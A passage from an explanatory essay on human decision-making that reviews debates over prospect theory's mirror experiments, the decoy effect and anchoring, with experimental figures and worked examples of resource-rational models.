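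Their explanation combines two kinds of confusion. Some subjects probably took the mirrors for lotteries, and others answered carelessly, which on a bounded scale mimics the fourfold pattern. Carelessness could also create the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, since a careless person strays from the average payoff in both. Simonsohn notes that a value of $11 for a 10% chance of $25 is too high even for prospect theory. (The 1992 estimates give about $3.70.)

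Oprea replies that the critics both dropped everyone who made an error and replaced means with medians. When he drops the same people but keeps the mean, the fourfold pattern and loss aversion still appear in the mirrors, and each deviation is statistically significant. About three quarters of the wrong valuations err in the direction prospect theory predicts. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also stays about as strong.

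He rejects the quiz as a measure of confusion because its purpose was to teach. Subjects had to correct each wrong answer before they could continue, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Only 10% of subjects gave answers that fitted a lottery on all three questions that could reveal this confusion. He thinks the total number of errors mostly measures how little effort a person made, and he shows that subjects with more quiz errors departed further from the average payoff in lotteries as well as in mirrors. If they had merely mistaken mirrors for lotteries, only their answers to mirrors should have changed.

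The median shows that the typical subject who passed the quiz valued mirrors correctly, but the mean shows that those who erred did so mostly in one direction. The direction of their errors is weak evidence of how they went wrong, because careless answers are skewed the same way. Oprea accepts that carelessness may be driving the results, but counts it among the shortcuts he wanted to measure. On that reading, both sides agree that careless or rough valuation can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. They still disagree about careful subjects, most of whom valued mirrors correctly but still undervalued likely gains in lotteries.

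Choices between two options would avoid the bounded-scale problem, but the two experiments that used them disagree. Simonsohn reports that Wu found people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but found no such difference with mirrors. But only about half of Wu's subjects took the 10% lottery. Oprea cites an experiment by the economist Ferdinand Vieider in which choices among mirrors were nearly identical to choices among lotteries.

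### Whether the conclusion follows from the data

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts for the sake of argument that mirrors produce the fourfold pattern, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never offered the theory as an account of rational choice, and wrote in 1979 that its departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also did not confine it to risk, since they based it on general principles of perception, such as the way people judge temperature or brightness by comparison with what they are used to. They would therefore have expected a similar pattern in riskless tasks.

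Wakker traces the misunderstanding to the word "preference". Economists usually use it for whatever a person's choices reveal, mistakes included. Oprea says in a footnote that he means only the ranking that matters for the person's welfare. In his sense, the claim that the pattern does not reflect preferences repeats what Kahneman and Tversky said. In the usual sense, Wakker thinks the claim is false, because attitudes to risk can share a cause with other judgments and still be attitudes to risk. He compares the mistake to denying that humans are human because they share most of their genes with other apes.

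In 2001 Wakker and two colleagues used prospect theory to remove the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion from people's stated preferences, so as to recover aims that a policy could reasonably serve. If people weight probabilities this way because the calculation is difficult, economists have another reason to correct for the weights, and they can keep using prospect theory to describe them.

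Oprea's replies bring him close to this position. He says the mirrors support an old reading of prospect theory as a description of mental shortcuts. So he and Wakker agree that the theory describes behaviour well and that the pattern is irrational. But Wakker bases his verdict not on the mirrors but on the standard arguments for the independence axiom, which Buchak and others reject. Someone who thinks a person may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcome will want evidence that lottery valuations in particular are mistakes. The mirrors provide this only if the same cause produces the pattern in both tasks.

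### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of finding out whether a choice is improvable, meaning that someone with the same aims and information who calculated perfectly would have chosen differently. Their seven experiments, with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions, examined caution about small gambles and the common ratio effect, in which people take more risk once both options become unlikely to pay.

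In their main experiment, 999 online subjects chose between bags of coloured tickets. One bag might pay $25 for certain, while another gave an 80% chance of $30. In the common ratio version of this problem, the chances were 20% and 16%. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half of the problems and $1 below it in the other half. A person who wanted only the highest average payoff would therefore take the safe option half the time, and so would a person who chose at random. The experimenters used three diagnostics:

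- **Understanding.** For each option, subjects filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour and the prize it would bring. A wrong table casts doubt on the choice.
- **Confidence.** After each choice, subjects rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Low confidence might show that they suspected a mistake.
- **Matching.** Subjects also made riskless choices modelled on the lotteries. Every ticket in the second bag, for example, paid 0.8 × $30. If people make the same pattern of choices here, where it is plainly wrong, the pattern may be wrong for lotteries too.

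The table shows how often subjects took the safe option when it was certain, and by how many percentage points this share fell in the common ratio version. In the riskless tasks, "safe" means the option that corresponds to the safe one in the risky tasks.

| Diagnostic | Choices | Took the safe option | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Lotteries, correct table | 75% | 15 points |
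| | Lotteries, wrong table | 67% | 8 points |
| Confidence | Lotteries, confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
| | Lotteries, confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Matching | Lotteries | 76% | 17 points |
| | Riskless tasks | 64% | 14 points |

Both patterns were stronger among people who filled in the table correctly, so the test of understanding does not imply that either is a mistake. The confidence test implies that failing to show the patterns is a mistake, while matching, Oprea's method, implies that the patterns themselves are mistakes. Either at least one of these tests is misleading, or they detect different kinds of error.

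The test of understanding misses some errors. The experimenters could check the test's accuracy on the riskless tasks, because those have right answers. Subjects chose the larger payment 97% of the time when they filled in the table correctly and 65% of the time when they filled it in wrongly. But about a quarter of all the wrong choices came from subjects who had filled in the table correctly. The share may be higher for lotteries, which give people more ways to go wrong.

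Subjects' confidence ratings reflected more than whether they thought they had chosen well. In a further experiment, 600 subjects rated eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident, four of which implied that they might have chosen badly. One of those four received the top rating in 22% of cases for lotteries, compared with 52% for riskless tasks. One of the other four received it in 87% of lottery cases (the percentages overlap because of ties). In half of the lottery cases, the main reason was that the chosen lottery might not pay. People who take gambles therefore report less confidence, even when they are content with the decision.

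This bears on cognitive uncertainty, which researchers also measure by asking people how sure they are. Bernheim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a question from a study by Enke, Graeber and two co-authors, which asks how certain people are that a choice is their best decision given their preferences and information. The share of lottery choices in which the main reason implied a poor choice rose only to 38%. Bernheim and colleagues do not dispute the finding that uncertain people respond less to probabilities, and it can still be true. In their own data, however, less confident subjects responded more strongly to changes in the lotteries and more weakly only in the riskless tasks.

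### When subjects are not confused

Matching fails if subjects think the riskless tasks involve risk. In the main experiment, some subjects filled in the tables just before each choice, and 12% of their tables for riskless tasks described an option that could pay different amounts. In those tasks, they took the "safe" option 71% of the time and showed a "common ratio effect" of 23 points. In their other riskless tasks, they took the "safe" option 53% of the time and the effect was 4 points.

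The experimenters then tried to prevent the confusion. In one version, a red box reminded subjects that a task involved no risk. In another, they copied Oprea's design more closely, using the same picture for both kinds of task, his quiz and, for half of the subjects, a similar reminder. Each cell below gives the share of subjects who chose the safe option, followed by the common ratio effect.

| Version | Lotteries | Riskless tasks |
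|---|---|---|
| Tables filled in after all the choices | 76%, 17 points | 64%, 14 points |
| Tables filled in before each choice | 74%, 15 points | 55%, 6 points |
| Reminder in a red box | 77%, 14 points | 56%, 8 points |
| Oprea's format with a reminder | 76%, 10 points | 53%, 2 points |
| Oprea's format, subjects with no quiz errors | 81%, 16 points | 49%, 0 points |

Confusion explains most of the similarity between subjects' choices in lotteries and in riskless tasks in these experiments. As subjects understood the riskless tasks better, they came close to choosing the larger payment without favouring the safe option, but they remained just as cautious with lotteries.

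The last row also tests Oprea's defence of his data. If quiz errors measured only low effort, and low effort produced the patterns in both tasks, careful subjects should have shown weaker patterns in lotteries too, but theirs were slightly stronger. Quiz errors in the main experiment also predicted which subjects would later mistake riskless tasks for risky ones, even though everyone had received corrections. Oprea did find stronger patterns in lotteries among people who made quiz errors. But he asked for prices, where careless answers exaggerate the fourfold pattern, whereas Bernheim and colleagues asked for choices, where careless answers weaken the evidence of caution.

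Some of the remaining similarity comes from people who distrust their own arithmetic. The last experiment varied which of the two riskless payments appeared as a formula. When only the smaller payment required a calculation, 93% of subjects correctly chose the larger one. When only the larger payment required a calculation, 84% did. Avoiding a sum you may have got wrong is reasonable caution, and it doesn't count against caution about real gambles. People also approached the two kinds of task differently. In one experiment, 82% said they had done calculations for the riskless tasks, but only 48% for the lotteries.

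These results weaken the best evidence that caution about likely gains is a calculation error, but they are much less informative about long shots. Bernheim and colleagues used no losses, never compared a sure amount with a chance below 10%, and averaged their figures for caution over gambles with chances from 10% to 90%. The preference for long shots is clear in the choices Ruggeri's team repeated, where the chance was 0.1%, and weaker at 10%, where Wu's subjects split about evenly. At 10%, much of the apparent taste for long shots may come from the way experimenters ask subjects to price gambles.

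Passing the test of understanding also does not show that a choice is good. Telling people a lottery's average payoff would show them exactly what its mirror is worth, but Oprea notes that in earlier studies it hardly changed how people valued the lottery itself. Someone who knows that a 90% chance of $25 pays $22.50 on average, and still prices it at $17, has not made an arithmetical error. She may dislike the risk that much or, as Oprea suggests, she may find it hard to work out how much she dislikes it and settle for a rough figure. Her table would be correct in both cases, and the confidence question cannot reliably distinguish doubt about her own tastes from doubt about whether the lottery will pay.

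## The decoy effect: when an inferior option changes the choice

Adding an option can change which of the existing options people choose, even when hardly anyone would pick the new one. Suppose a shop sells two brands of beer. Brand A costs $1.80 for a six-pack and scores 50 out of 100 in blind tastings, while brand B costs $2.60 and scores 70. A shopper prefers B. The shop then adds brand D, which costs $1.80 and scores 40. D costs the same as A and tastes worse, but it is still cheaper than B. The shopper now buys A. Psychologists call this the decoy effect or the attraction effect.

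No fixed ranking of the brands can produce this switch. If she chooses B over A, she ranks B above A, and a new brand can't change that order. She might switch from B to D, but not from B to A.

Letting her tastes vary at random doesn't explain the effect. On any day when she picks A out of the three brands, A ranks above B, so she would also have picked A out of the two. So unless adding D changes her tastes, it cannot make her buy A more often. The same holds for a group of shoppers who each have their own ranking. The condition that adding an option never raises another option's share is called regularity, and most older models of random choice imply it.

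### The original demonstrations

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) had 153 business students choose between cars, between restaurants, and likewise for beers, lotteries, television sets and film, with each option described by only two numbers. Adding a decoy raised the share of the option it resembled by 9.2 percentage points on average, although students chose the decoy itself only 2% of the time. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%.

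The effect was much smaller when the same people chose both with and without the decoys. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the favoured options' share fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and his co-authors suspected that many students had simply repeated their earlier answers.

The behavioural economist Dan Ariely made the effect famous in his 2008 book *Predictably Irrational*. He offered students at MIT three subscriptions to *The Economist*: online for $59, print for $125, or both for $125. No one took print alone, and 84% took both. When he removed the print-only offer, the share taking both fell to 32%.

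### Where the effect disappears

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, failed to replicate Ariely's result. They ran 38 studies, and whether the effect appeared depended on how they presented the options:

| Presentation | Tests | Significant decoy effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers plus a picture or verbal description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one feature that people saw, tasted or otherwise judged without numbers | 27 | 0 |

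In one study, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. Adding a decoy, a 28% chance of $30, raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37% when the chances appeared as numbers. When the chances appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it. Subjects had probably noticed that the decoy was worse, since almost nobody picked it and subjects in a related study read the wheels accurately.

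Sometimes the decoy hurt the option it resembled. Adding a bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water" cut the share choosing Volvic spring water from 70% to 52%. A half-strength grape drink seemed to put people off the normal one, though that result could be due to chance. Frederick and colleagues suggest that a bad product can taint similar ones. They also saw a reversal with photographs of television pictures, but it did not recur when they repeated the study with about 4,000 people online.

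In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product. They succeeded 11 times, fewer than they would have expected if the effect were robust. When they used pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, the success rate was no better than chance.

The effect seems to exist in shops, but it is small. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They studied pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other was rated higher on a wine app. When one of the pair beat the average of the other wines in the shop on both price and rating, its share of the pair's sales rose by one or two percentage points. The shift nearly vanished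 among frequent wine buyers.

Devine and colleagues had to infer what was on the shelves from what people bought that day, so their data leave out wines that nobody bought, which would be the purest decoys. Shops also choose their stock to suit their customers, so some of the shift may come from differences between shops' customers.

### What a menu can reveal

People can learn something from an option they would never choose. In a 1957 book, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a man in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon instead of steak because he fears that a poor cook would ruin the steak. When the waiter mentions that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs, the man switches to steak. He dislikes snails and frogs' legs, but he thinks a restaurant that offers them probably has a good cook.

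The diner always ranks well-cooked steak first, then salmon, then badly cooked steak. The longer menu changes only what he believes about the kitchen. This explanation does more than redescribe his choice, because it predicts that if a friend had already vouched for the cook, the diner would order steak whether or not snails were on the menu.

The economist Emir Kamenica built a market model on a similar idea in 2008. Suppose a shopper doesn't know how much a camera's sharpness matters to people like her, but the manufacturer does. The manufacturer has more reason to sell an expensive, very sharp model if many customers value sharpness. When the shopper sees such a model in the shop, she can reasonably infer that sharpness matters and buy a mid-priced model instead of the cheapest. Manufacturers then have a reason to offer an expensive model at a loss, to raise demand for the others.

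Kamenica's shopper learns from seeing an expensive product, but a decoy is just an inferior one. The cognitive scientists Pradeep Shenoy and Angela Yu proposed in 2013 that a decoy changes people's idea of a fair price. The beer buyer sees from brand D that $1.80 sometimes buys a score of only 40. If she had thought $1.80 normally buys a score of 50 and now thinks it buys 45, brand A looks like a bargain.

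Inferences like these justify a choice under three conditions:

- The chooser lacks a fact that matters to her.
- What is on the menu depends on that fact.
- She allows for the seller's motives.

Ariely's subscription offer puts the third condition in doubt. The print-only price makes print look worth $125 and the online edition look free, but a publisher could include that option just to create this impression.

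Laboratory experiments usually fail the second condition, because the experimenter picks the decoy and it gives no information about any market. A subject who believes the beers are real products may still be reasonable to draw the inference. That defense doesn't apply to the gambles. The decoy nearly doubled the share choosing a 28% chance of $33, even though the odds and prizes were on the page and no fact about a market could make that gamble more attractive.

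*Learning What to Want* also objects that if a menu teaches people something lasting about the options, they should keep their new preference when they next see the original pair. It cites experiments and market data in which the effect could be produced repeatedly.

### Comparisons when values are uncertain

A chooser may instead know that brand A costs $1.80 and scores 50, but not exactly how much that is worth to her. She can still see at once that A is better than D. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) shows that this comparison is evidence about A and B.

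Suppose the values of A, B and D are independent draws from the same range of possibilities. Then six orders, from best to worst, are equally likely: ABD, ADB, BAD, BDA, DAB and DBA. If A beats D, only ABD, ADB and BAD remain. A beats B in two of those three, so the probability that A is better than B rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The comparison also raises her average payoff. Suppose each option is worth somewhere between $0 and $10 to her, with every amount equally likely, and she knows nothing else about them. Once she learns that A beats D, A is worth $6.67 on average, and B is still worth $5. If she ignored the decoy and tossed a coin between A and B, she would get $5.83 on average, so choosing A gains her 83 cents.

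A chooser usually has some idea of what the options are worth. Howes and colleagues simulated millions of choices among three randomly generated gambles. One simulated chooser estimated each gamble's expected value with random error. Another used the same estimates but also compared the gambles by probability and by prize. With no error, both earned the maximum. As the error grew, the second chooser's earnings fell less.

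The model reproduces several experimental results. In 1991 the psychologist Douglas Wedell had people choose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and payoff, or a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both. In about a fifth of cases, people's choice switched with the decoy, to whichever gamble was better than it on both counts. A control decoy that paid less than both gambles had no effect, as the model predicts. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016), the effect persisted when one gamble was somewhat better on average but disappeared when it was much better. We should expect this if people rely on comparisons only when they can't tell which gamble is worth more.

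The argument depends on how the decoy was chosen. Suppose an experimenter picks A and B, tosses a coin, and makes D a slightly worse copy of whichever option the coin selects. A subject who knows this and sees that A beats D learns nothing about whether A is better than B, because the experimenter designed D to be worse than A. The probability that A is better than B stays at 1/2.

This problem is less serious here than for inferences about the market, because the chooser is just as uncertain about her own valuation in a laboratory, whoever designed the menu. A habit of using comparisons may help her across the menus she meets elsewhere, and it does her little harm in an experiment where the options are nearly equal. For example, the gambles in Frederick and colleagues' study had average payoffs of $8.76 and $9.24.

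Even outside the laboratory, letting a decoy influence a choice helps only if the options differ in overall value. In Howes and colleagues' simulations, the decoy effect disappeared and then reversed as the chance of winning became almost exactly inversely proportional to the prize. In a market where prices track quality that closely, shoppers would learn from a dominated product that it was a bad buy, but little about the other products.

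This model has trouble explaining the results with pictures. It predicts a larger decoy effect when values are harder to estimate, and a shaded wheel should be at least as hard to evaluate as "28%", yet the effect vanished with the wheels. People who taste a drink may know well enough how much they like it, but that doesn't explain the result with the wheels. An older explanation is that people look for a reason they can give to others, and "this one beats that one" is easiest to state with numbers. That would explain the choice without justifying it, since A beating D is not in itself a reason to prefer A to B.

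The model also predicts that people will avoid an option if they see a better one that they cannot have. One experiment with gambles found this. But when Jonathan Pettibone and Wedell tested the prediction with consumer products, only 27 of 262 participants consistently behaved this way, while 79 consistently did the opposite.

### When the habit picks the wrong option

Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, reaches a similar result from the observation that similar things are easier to compare. It is easier to judge which of two triangles is larger if they have the same shape. In Natenzon's model, the probability of choosing option i over option j is:

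P(i over j) = Φ(√(p/2)·(μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(1 − σᵢⱼ))

Here μ is an option's true value, p is how precise the chooser's information is, σᵢⱼ is how similar the two options are, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The more similar the options, the smaller the denominator and the fewer mistakes the chooser makes. With three options, the chooser combines all her impressions and picks the option with the highest expected value.

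Natenzon tested the model on animals. The biologists Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan had let female túngara frogs choose among loudspeakers that played male calls:

| Calls on offer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 37% | 63% | |
| A and C | 84% | | 16% |
| B and C | | 69% | 31% |
| All three | 55% | 28% | 17% |

Lea and Ryan concluded that the frogs were irrational, because adding the inferior call C made most of them switch from B to A. In *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, Natenzon (2016) argues that a single ranking fits the data, with B best (a value of 1.96), then A (0.45), then C (−0.57). The frogs picked A over C more reliably than B over C, even though B is further above C, because A and C are easy to compare. Natenzon's model makes the observed choices at least 360 times more likely than any model in which each frog has a ranking that the menu does not affect.

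If Natenzon's estimates are right, adding C made the frogs' choices worse, since the share choosing the best call fell from 63% to 28%. Using the comparison is the best policy across all the sets of calls a frog might hear, but it can mislead her about a particular set. Her way of deciding is therefore justified, even when a particular choice could be better.

People seem to treat the decoy effect in their own choices as a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects usually corrected such choices once they saw the conflict, and *Fast, Then Slow* (Gaudeul and Crosetto, 2023) reports that the effect declines as people revise their first choices. This is consistent with the noisy-value model, because a comparison that helps at first glance no longer helps once a person has studied the options carefully.

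### Limits on how the brain codes value

Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, so they cannot represent every possible amount with equal precision. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain adjusts its scale to the options at hand, an idea called efficient coding. In 2012 Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer showed that a limit on firing rates can produce decoy effects.

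In the beer example, A and B differ by 20 quality points, which is the whole range of quality. Adding D, with a score of 40, stretches that range to 30 points, so the same difference covers two thirds of it. The range of prices is still 80 cents. B's advantage in quality therefore seems smaller, while A's advantage in price seems as large as before.

A simple version of this account does not fit the experiments well. In Huber and colleagues' study, a decoy that scored 30 should have stretched the range further than one that scored 40, but both types raised the favoured option's share by about 13 points. Wedell's control decoy also widened the range of prizes but had no effect. Nor does the account explain why decoy effects are absent with pictures, since limits on nerve cells should apply at least as much to what people see as to numbers they read.

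Where the account does hold, it justifies adjusting the scale only if the gain in precision outweighs the errors the adjustment causes. It gives the beer buyer no reason to think that 20 points of quality are worth less to her because a worse beer is on the shelf. If she would pay an extra 80 cents for those points before D is on the shelf, she can use the same figure afterwards.

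## Anchoring: when a biased estimate is the best use of limited thought

An irrelevant number can move an estimate much as an inferior product can move a choice. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an exact figure. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Psychologists call the number an anchor and its effect on the estimate anchoring.

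People also supply anchors themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. They probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward by too little, a strategy Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring and adjustment.

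### Estimates and prices

Anchoring of estimates is easy to reproduce. In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people to estimate 15 quantities, such as the population of Chicago. They took a low and a high anchor for each quantity from the guesses of people who had seen no anchor. On average, answers given after the high anchor exceeded those given after the low anchor by about half the distance between the two anchors. In 2014 a large replication project, Many Labs, repeated four of these questions in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people. The anchors moved the answers by more than one standard deviation on all four.

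Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported a similar effect on prices in 2003. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a dollar price and said whether she would buy each product at that price. Then she stated the most she would pay, knowing she might have to buy. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

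The students still ranked the products sensibly. Nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Each student's prices would therefore largely pass a consistency test, even though their general level came from the student's social security number.

Later studies have found much weaker anchoring effects on prices. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In 2020 Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a plainly random price, and the price had no detectable effect. A meta-analysis by Maniadis and two colleagues in 2021 found a moderate average effect on prices, smaller than the one in the 2003 study. Anchors may affect prices less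 than they affect guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations because most people have no idea of that number, while many have some idea of what they would pay for wine.

### The steps of resource-rational analysis

If thinking takes time, a person may do best to stop adjusting while her estimate is still too close to the anchor. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, proposed this explanation. Researchers reach such a result by resource-rational analysis, which has five steps:

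1. Specify the problem. Here, a person must estimate an unknown quantity. What she knows makes some values more plausible than others, and a wrong answer costs her more the further it is from the truth.
2. Assume a set of mental operations and a cost for each. Here, she can think of a small random change to her current estimate and compare the plausibility of the old and new values. Each such adjustment takes a fixed amount of time.
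3. Derive the strategy that does best with those operations once their cost is counted.
4. Compare the strategy with what people do.
5. If the two disagree, revise the assumptions in the first two steps and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

In the second step, she always accepts a change that makes her estimate more plausible. If the new value is only half as plausible as the old one, she accepts it half the time. Statisticians use this procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, to explore complicated probability distributions. After enough adjustments, the estimate visits each value in proportion to its plausibility, wherever it started. Until then, during a period called burn-in, the estimate still depends on the starting value. Lieder and colleagues found that estimates become reasonably accurate long before burn-in is over.

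The third step then amounts to choosing the number of adjustments, t, that minimises

expected cost of error after t adjustments + γ·t

where γ is the cost of the time that one adjustment takes.

Suppose a woman has to predict how late a bus will be, and her first guess is 8 minutes below the figure that unlimited thought would give her. Each minute of error costs her 10 points and each second of thinking costs 30. An adjustment takes half a second, so γ is 15 points. To keep the sums simple, let each adjustment halve the remaining gap instead of moving at random:

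| Adjustments | Remaining gap | Cost of error | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 minutes | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 minute | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 4 | 30 seconds | 5 | 60 | 65 |

She should stop after two adjustments, with her answer still 2 minutes too low, because a third would take off 10 points for error but add 15 points for time. In the full model, too, each adjustment reduces error by less than the one before, so it is usually best to stop well before the anchor's influence has worn off.

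### Predictions about time, incentives and distance

If the woman's time becomes twice as valuable, she should stop after one adjustment, 4 minutes short. If errors become twice as harmful, she should make three adjustments, ending 1 minute short. She does not know in advance how far off her first guess is, so the model supposes that she settles on a number of adjustments that suits the kind of question. With two adjustments, a first guess that is 16 minutes off leaves her 4 minutes short instead of 2, so the bias grows in proportion to the anchor's distance from the correct answer.

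Several older experiments fit these predictions. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich asked questions for which people supply their own anchor, such as the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, where many people start from 100°C and adjust downwards. On average, people moved the whole way to the correct answer when they could concentrate, but only 72% of the way while they were memorising eight letters. In an experiment by Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker, students first compared the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe with a number based on their telephone number. Their estimates rose steadily with that number. The model predicts this rise, although it predicts too strong an effect for the highest anchors, and other researchers have found that making an already absurd anchor more extreme has little further effect.

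Epley and Gilovich found that paying for accuracy increased adjustment when people had found their own anchor, but not when the experimenter had provided one. They concluded that provided anchors work by a different process. The model can explain both results with one process, because people knew less about the quantities in the questions with provided anchors. People who find the values on both sides of an anchor about equally plausible will accept steps in either direction, so extra steps hardly change their estimate on average. Consistent with this account, Joseph Simmons and two colleagues found in 2010 that incentives worked better with provided anchors when the experimenters told people whether the true value was higher or lower.

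### Charging people for time and for errors

The older experiments did not penalize time spent thinking. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, did, using a task like the one in the worked example. Online participants saw ten past departures of a bus and then predicted when a commuter would leave, given when he had reached the stop. They lost 30 points per second of thinking in some rounds, 10 points per unit of error in others, and both or neither in the rest. Twenty-four participants received no anchor from the experimenter. Another 43 first said whether the bus would leave before or after a stated time, which served as the anchor.

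The researchers inferred each person's adjustment from how closely her predictions followed the true departure times. The table shows it as a share of the distance from the anchor to the true time:

| | Participant's own anchor | Experimenter's anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |
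| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |

In both experiments, people adjusted most when only errors were costly and least when only time was costly, as the model predicts. The percentages do not show how thoroughly anyone thought. Bus delays are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would not have fully tracked the true times, and the analysis would have counted the shortfall as too little adjustment. Only the differences between the rows bear on the theory. Lieder and colleagues also note that with two levels of each cost, they cannot tell whether people vary the number of adjustments gradually or just switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking. The stakes were also tiny, with a maximum bonus for 80 predictions of $0.80 in the experiment without provided anchors and $2.20 in the one with them.

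### Starting from a random number

Even if people adjust as well as they can, a random number seems a poor place to start. Supporters of the model reply partly that, in conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 65 usually has a reason for picking 65. That is a fair defence in daily life, but Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had watched the number come off a wheel, so it carried no more information than the decoys that experimenters design.

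Another answer is that a better starting point also takes time to find. In the worked example, the woman loses 70 points in all after two adjustments if her first guess is 16 minutes off, and 50 if it is 8 minutes off. She gains by replacing the worse guess only if she can find the better one in less than two thirds of a second. People who know little about a quantity may have no better starting point anyway. In a survey that used no anchor, people put Attila's defeat around the year 950 on average. It happened in 451, so many of the anchors based on telephone numbers, which ran from about 400 to 1400, were closer to the truth than the typical guess. There is also some evidence that people discard anchors they find implausible. Even the model's supporters consider it an open question whether people choose their anchors as well as they could.

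These defences do not carry over easily to prices. Someone estimating a date is looking for a fact, and a number in the question might be a clue to it. A keyboard's value to a student depends on how much she would use it and what else she could buy, and her social security number is no clue to either. If she bids $16 for a keyboard she would gladly have bought for $40, she may miss a good purchase, and saving a few seconds of thought could hardly make up for that.

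### Whether such models can fit anything

In the worked example, stopping after two adjustments is best if each one costs between 10 and 20 points. If the woman stopped after one, we could say that an adjustment costs her between 20 and 40 points, and if she stopped after three, between 5 and 10. Theorists can make almost any stopping point optimal by choosing a suitable cost, and they can also choose which mental operations the model includes. In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a similar complaint about Bayesian models, which describe the mind as reasoning by the rules of probability. They called many of these models "just-so stories" because researchers could choose the assumptions after seeing the data.

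The anchoring model has been open to this criticism. When researchers fitted it to published experiments, the estimated number of adjustments ranged from 5 in one condition to 1,000 in another. Reproducing the effect of memorising eight letters required a penalty for each adjustment about 1,500 times larger than usual. Some of the variation in the number of adjustments is harmless, since a few large adjustments can have the same effect as many small ones. But nobody measured the 1,500-fold increase independently.

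Modellers also disagree about what the mind is trying to achieve and what limits it. *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021) describes three common goals: preserving as much information as possible, keeping squared errors small and earning the largest reward. It measures the limits in units of information, whereas the anchoring model measures them in time. Some critics of resource-rational analysis want modellers to commit to a single kind of limit for all tasks, because otherwise they can invent a new limit for each new bias. Others doubt that any sensible accounting of mental effort could justify driving drunk or risking death for a selfie.

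Supporters reply that resource-rational analysis is a method for generating models, so no single experiment can refute it, though each model it generates can still fail. For example, models that assume different goals predict different choices, and Bhui and colleagues cite evidence on paid decisions that favours one model over rivals that maximise accuracy or reward. Supporters also concede that nobody yet knows how close people come to the best use of their resources.

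This reply works only if researchers fix the assumptions before they look at the behaviour they want to explain. The anchoring model passed one check of this kind. Researchers estimated the number of adjustments from Epley and Gilovich's questions with self-generated anchors, and got 5 without incentives and 9 with them. With the same numbers applied to the questions with provided anchors, the model correctly predicted that incentives would make no difference, since people would adjust 44% of the way with or without them. The bus experiments are also a fair test, because the researchers set the costs themselves.

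Another approach is to change the task so that a shortcut stops working. *Beyond Suboptimality* (Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu, 2025) tried this with visual perception. Participants saw 49 circles in four colours for half a second, then picked the more common colour from the options on the screen. In an earlier study, the most common colour was always among the options, and people seemed to keep only that colour in mind. Lee et al. suspected that people ignored the other colours because they didn't need them, whereas some psychologists had attributed this to a limit of the mind.

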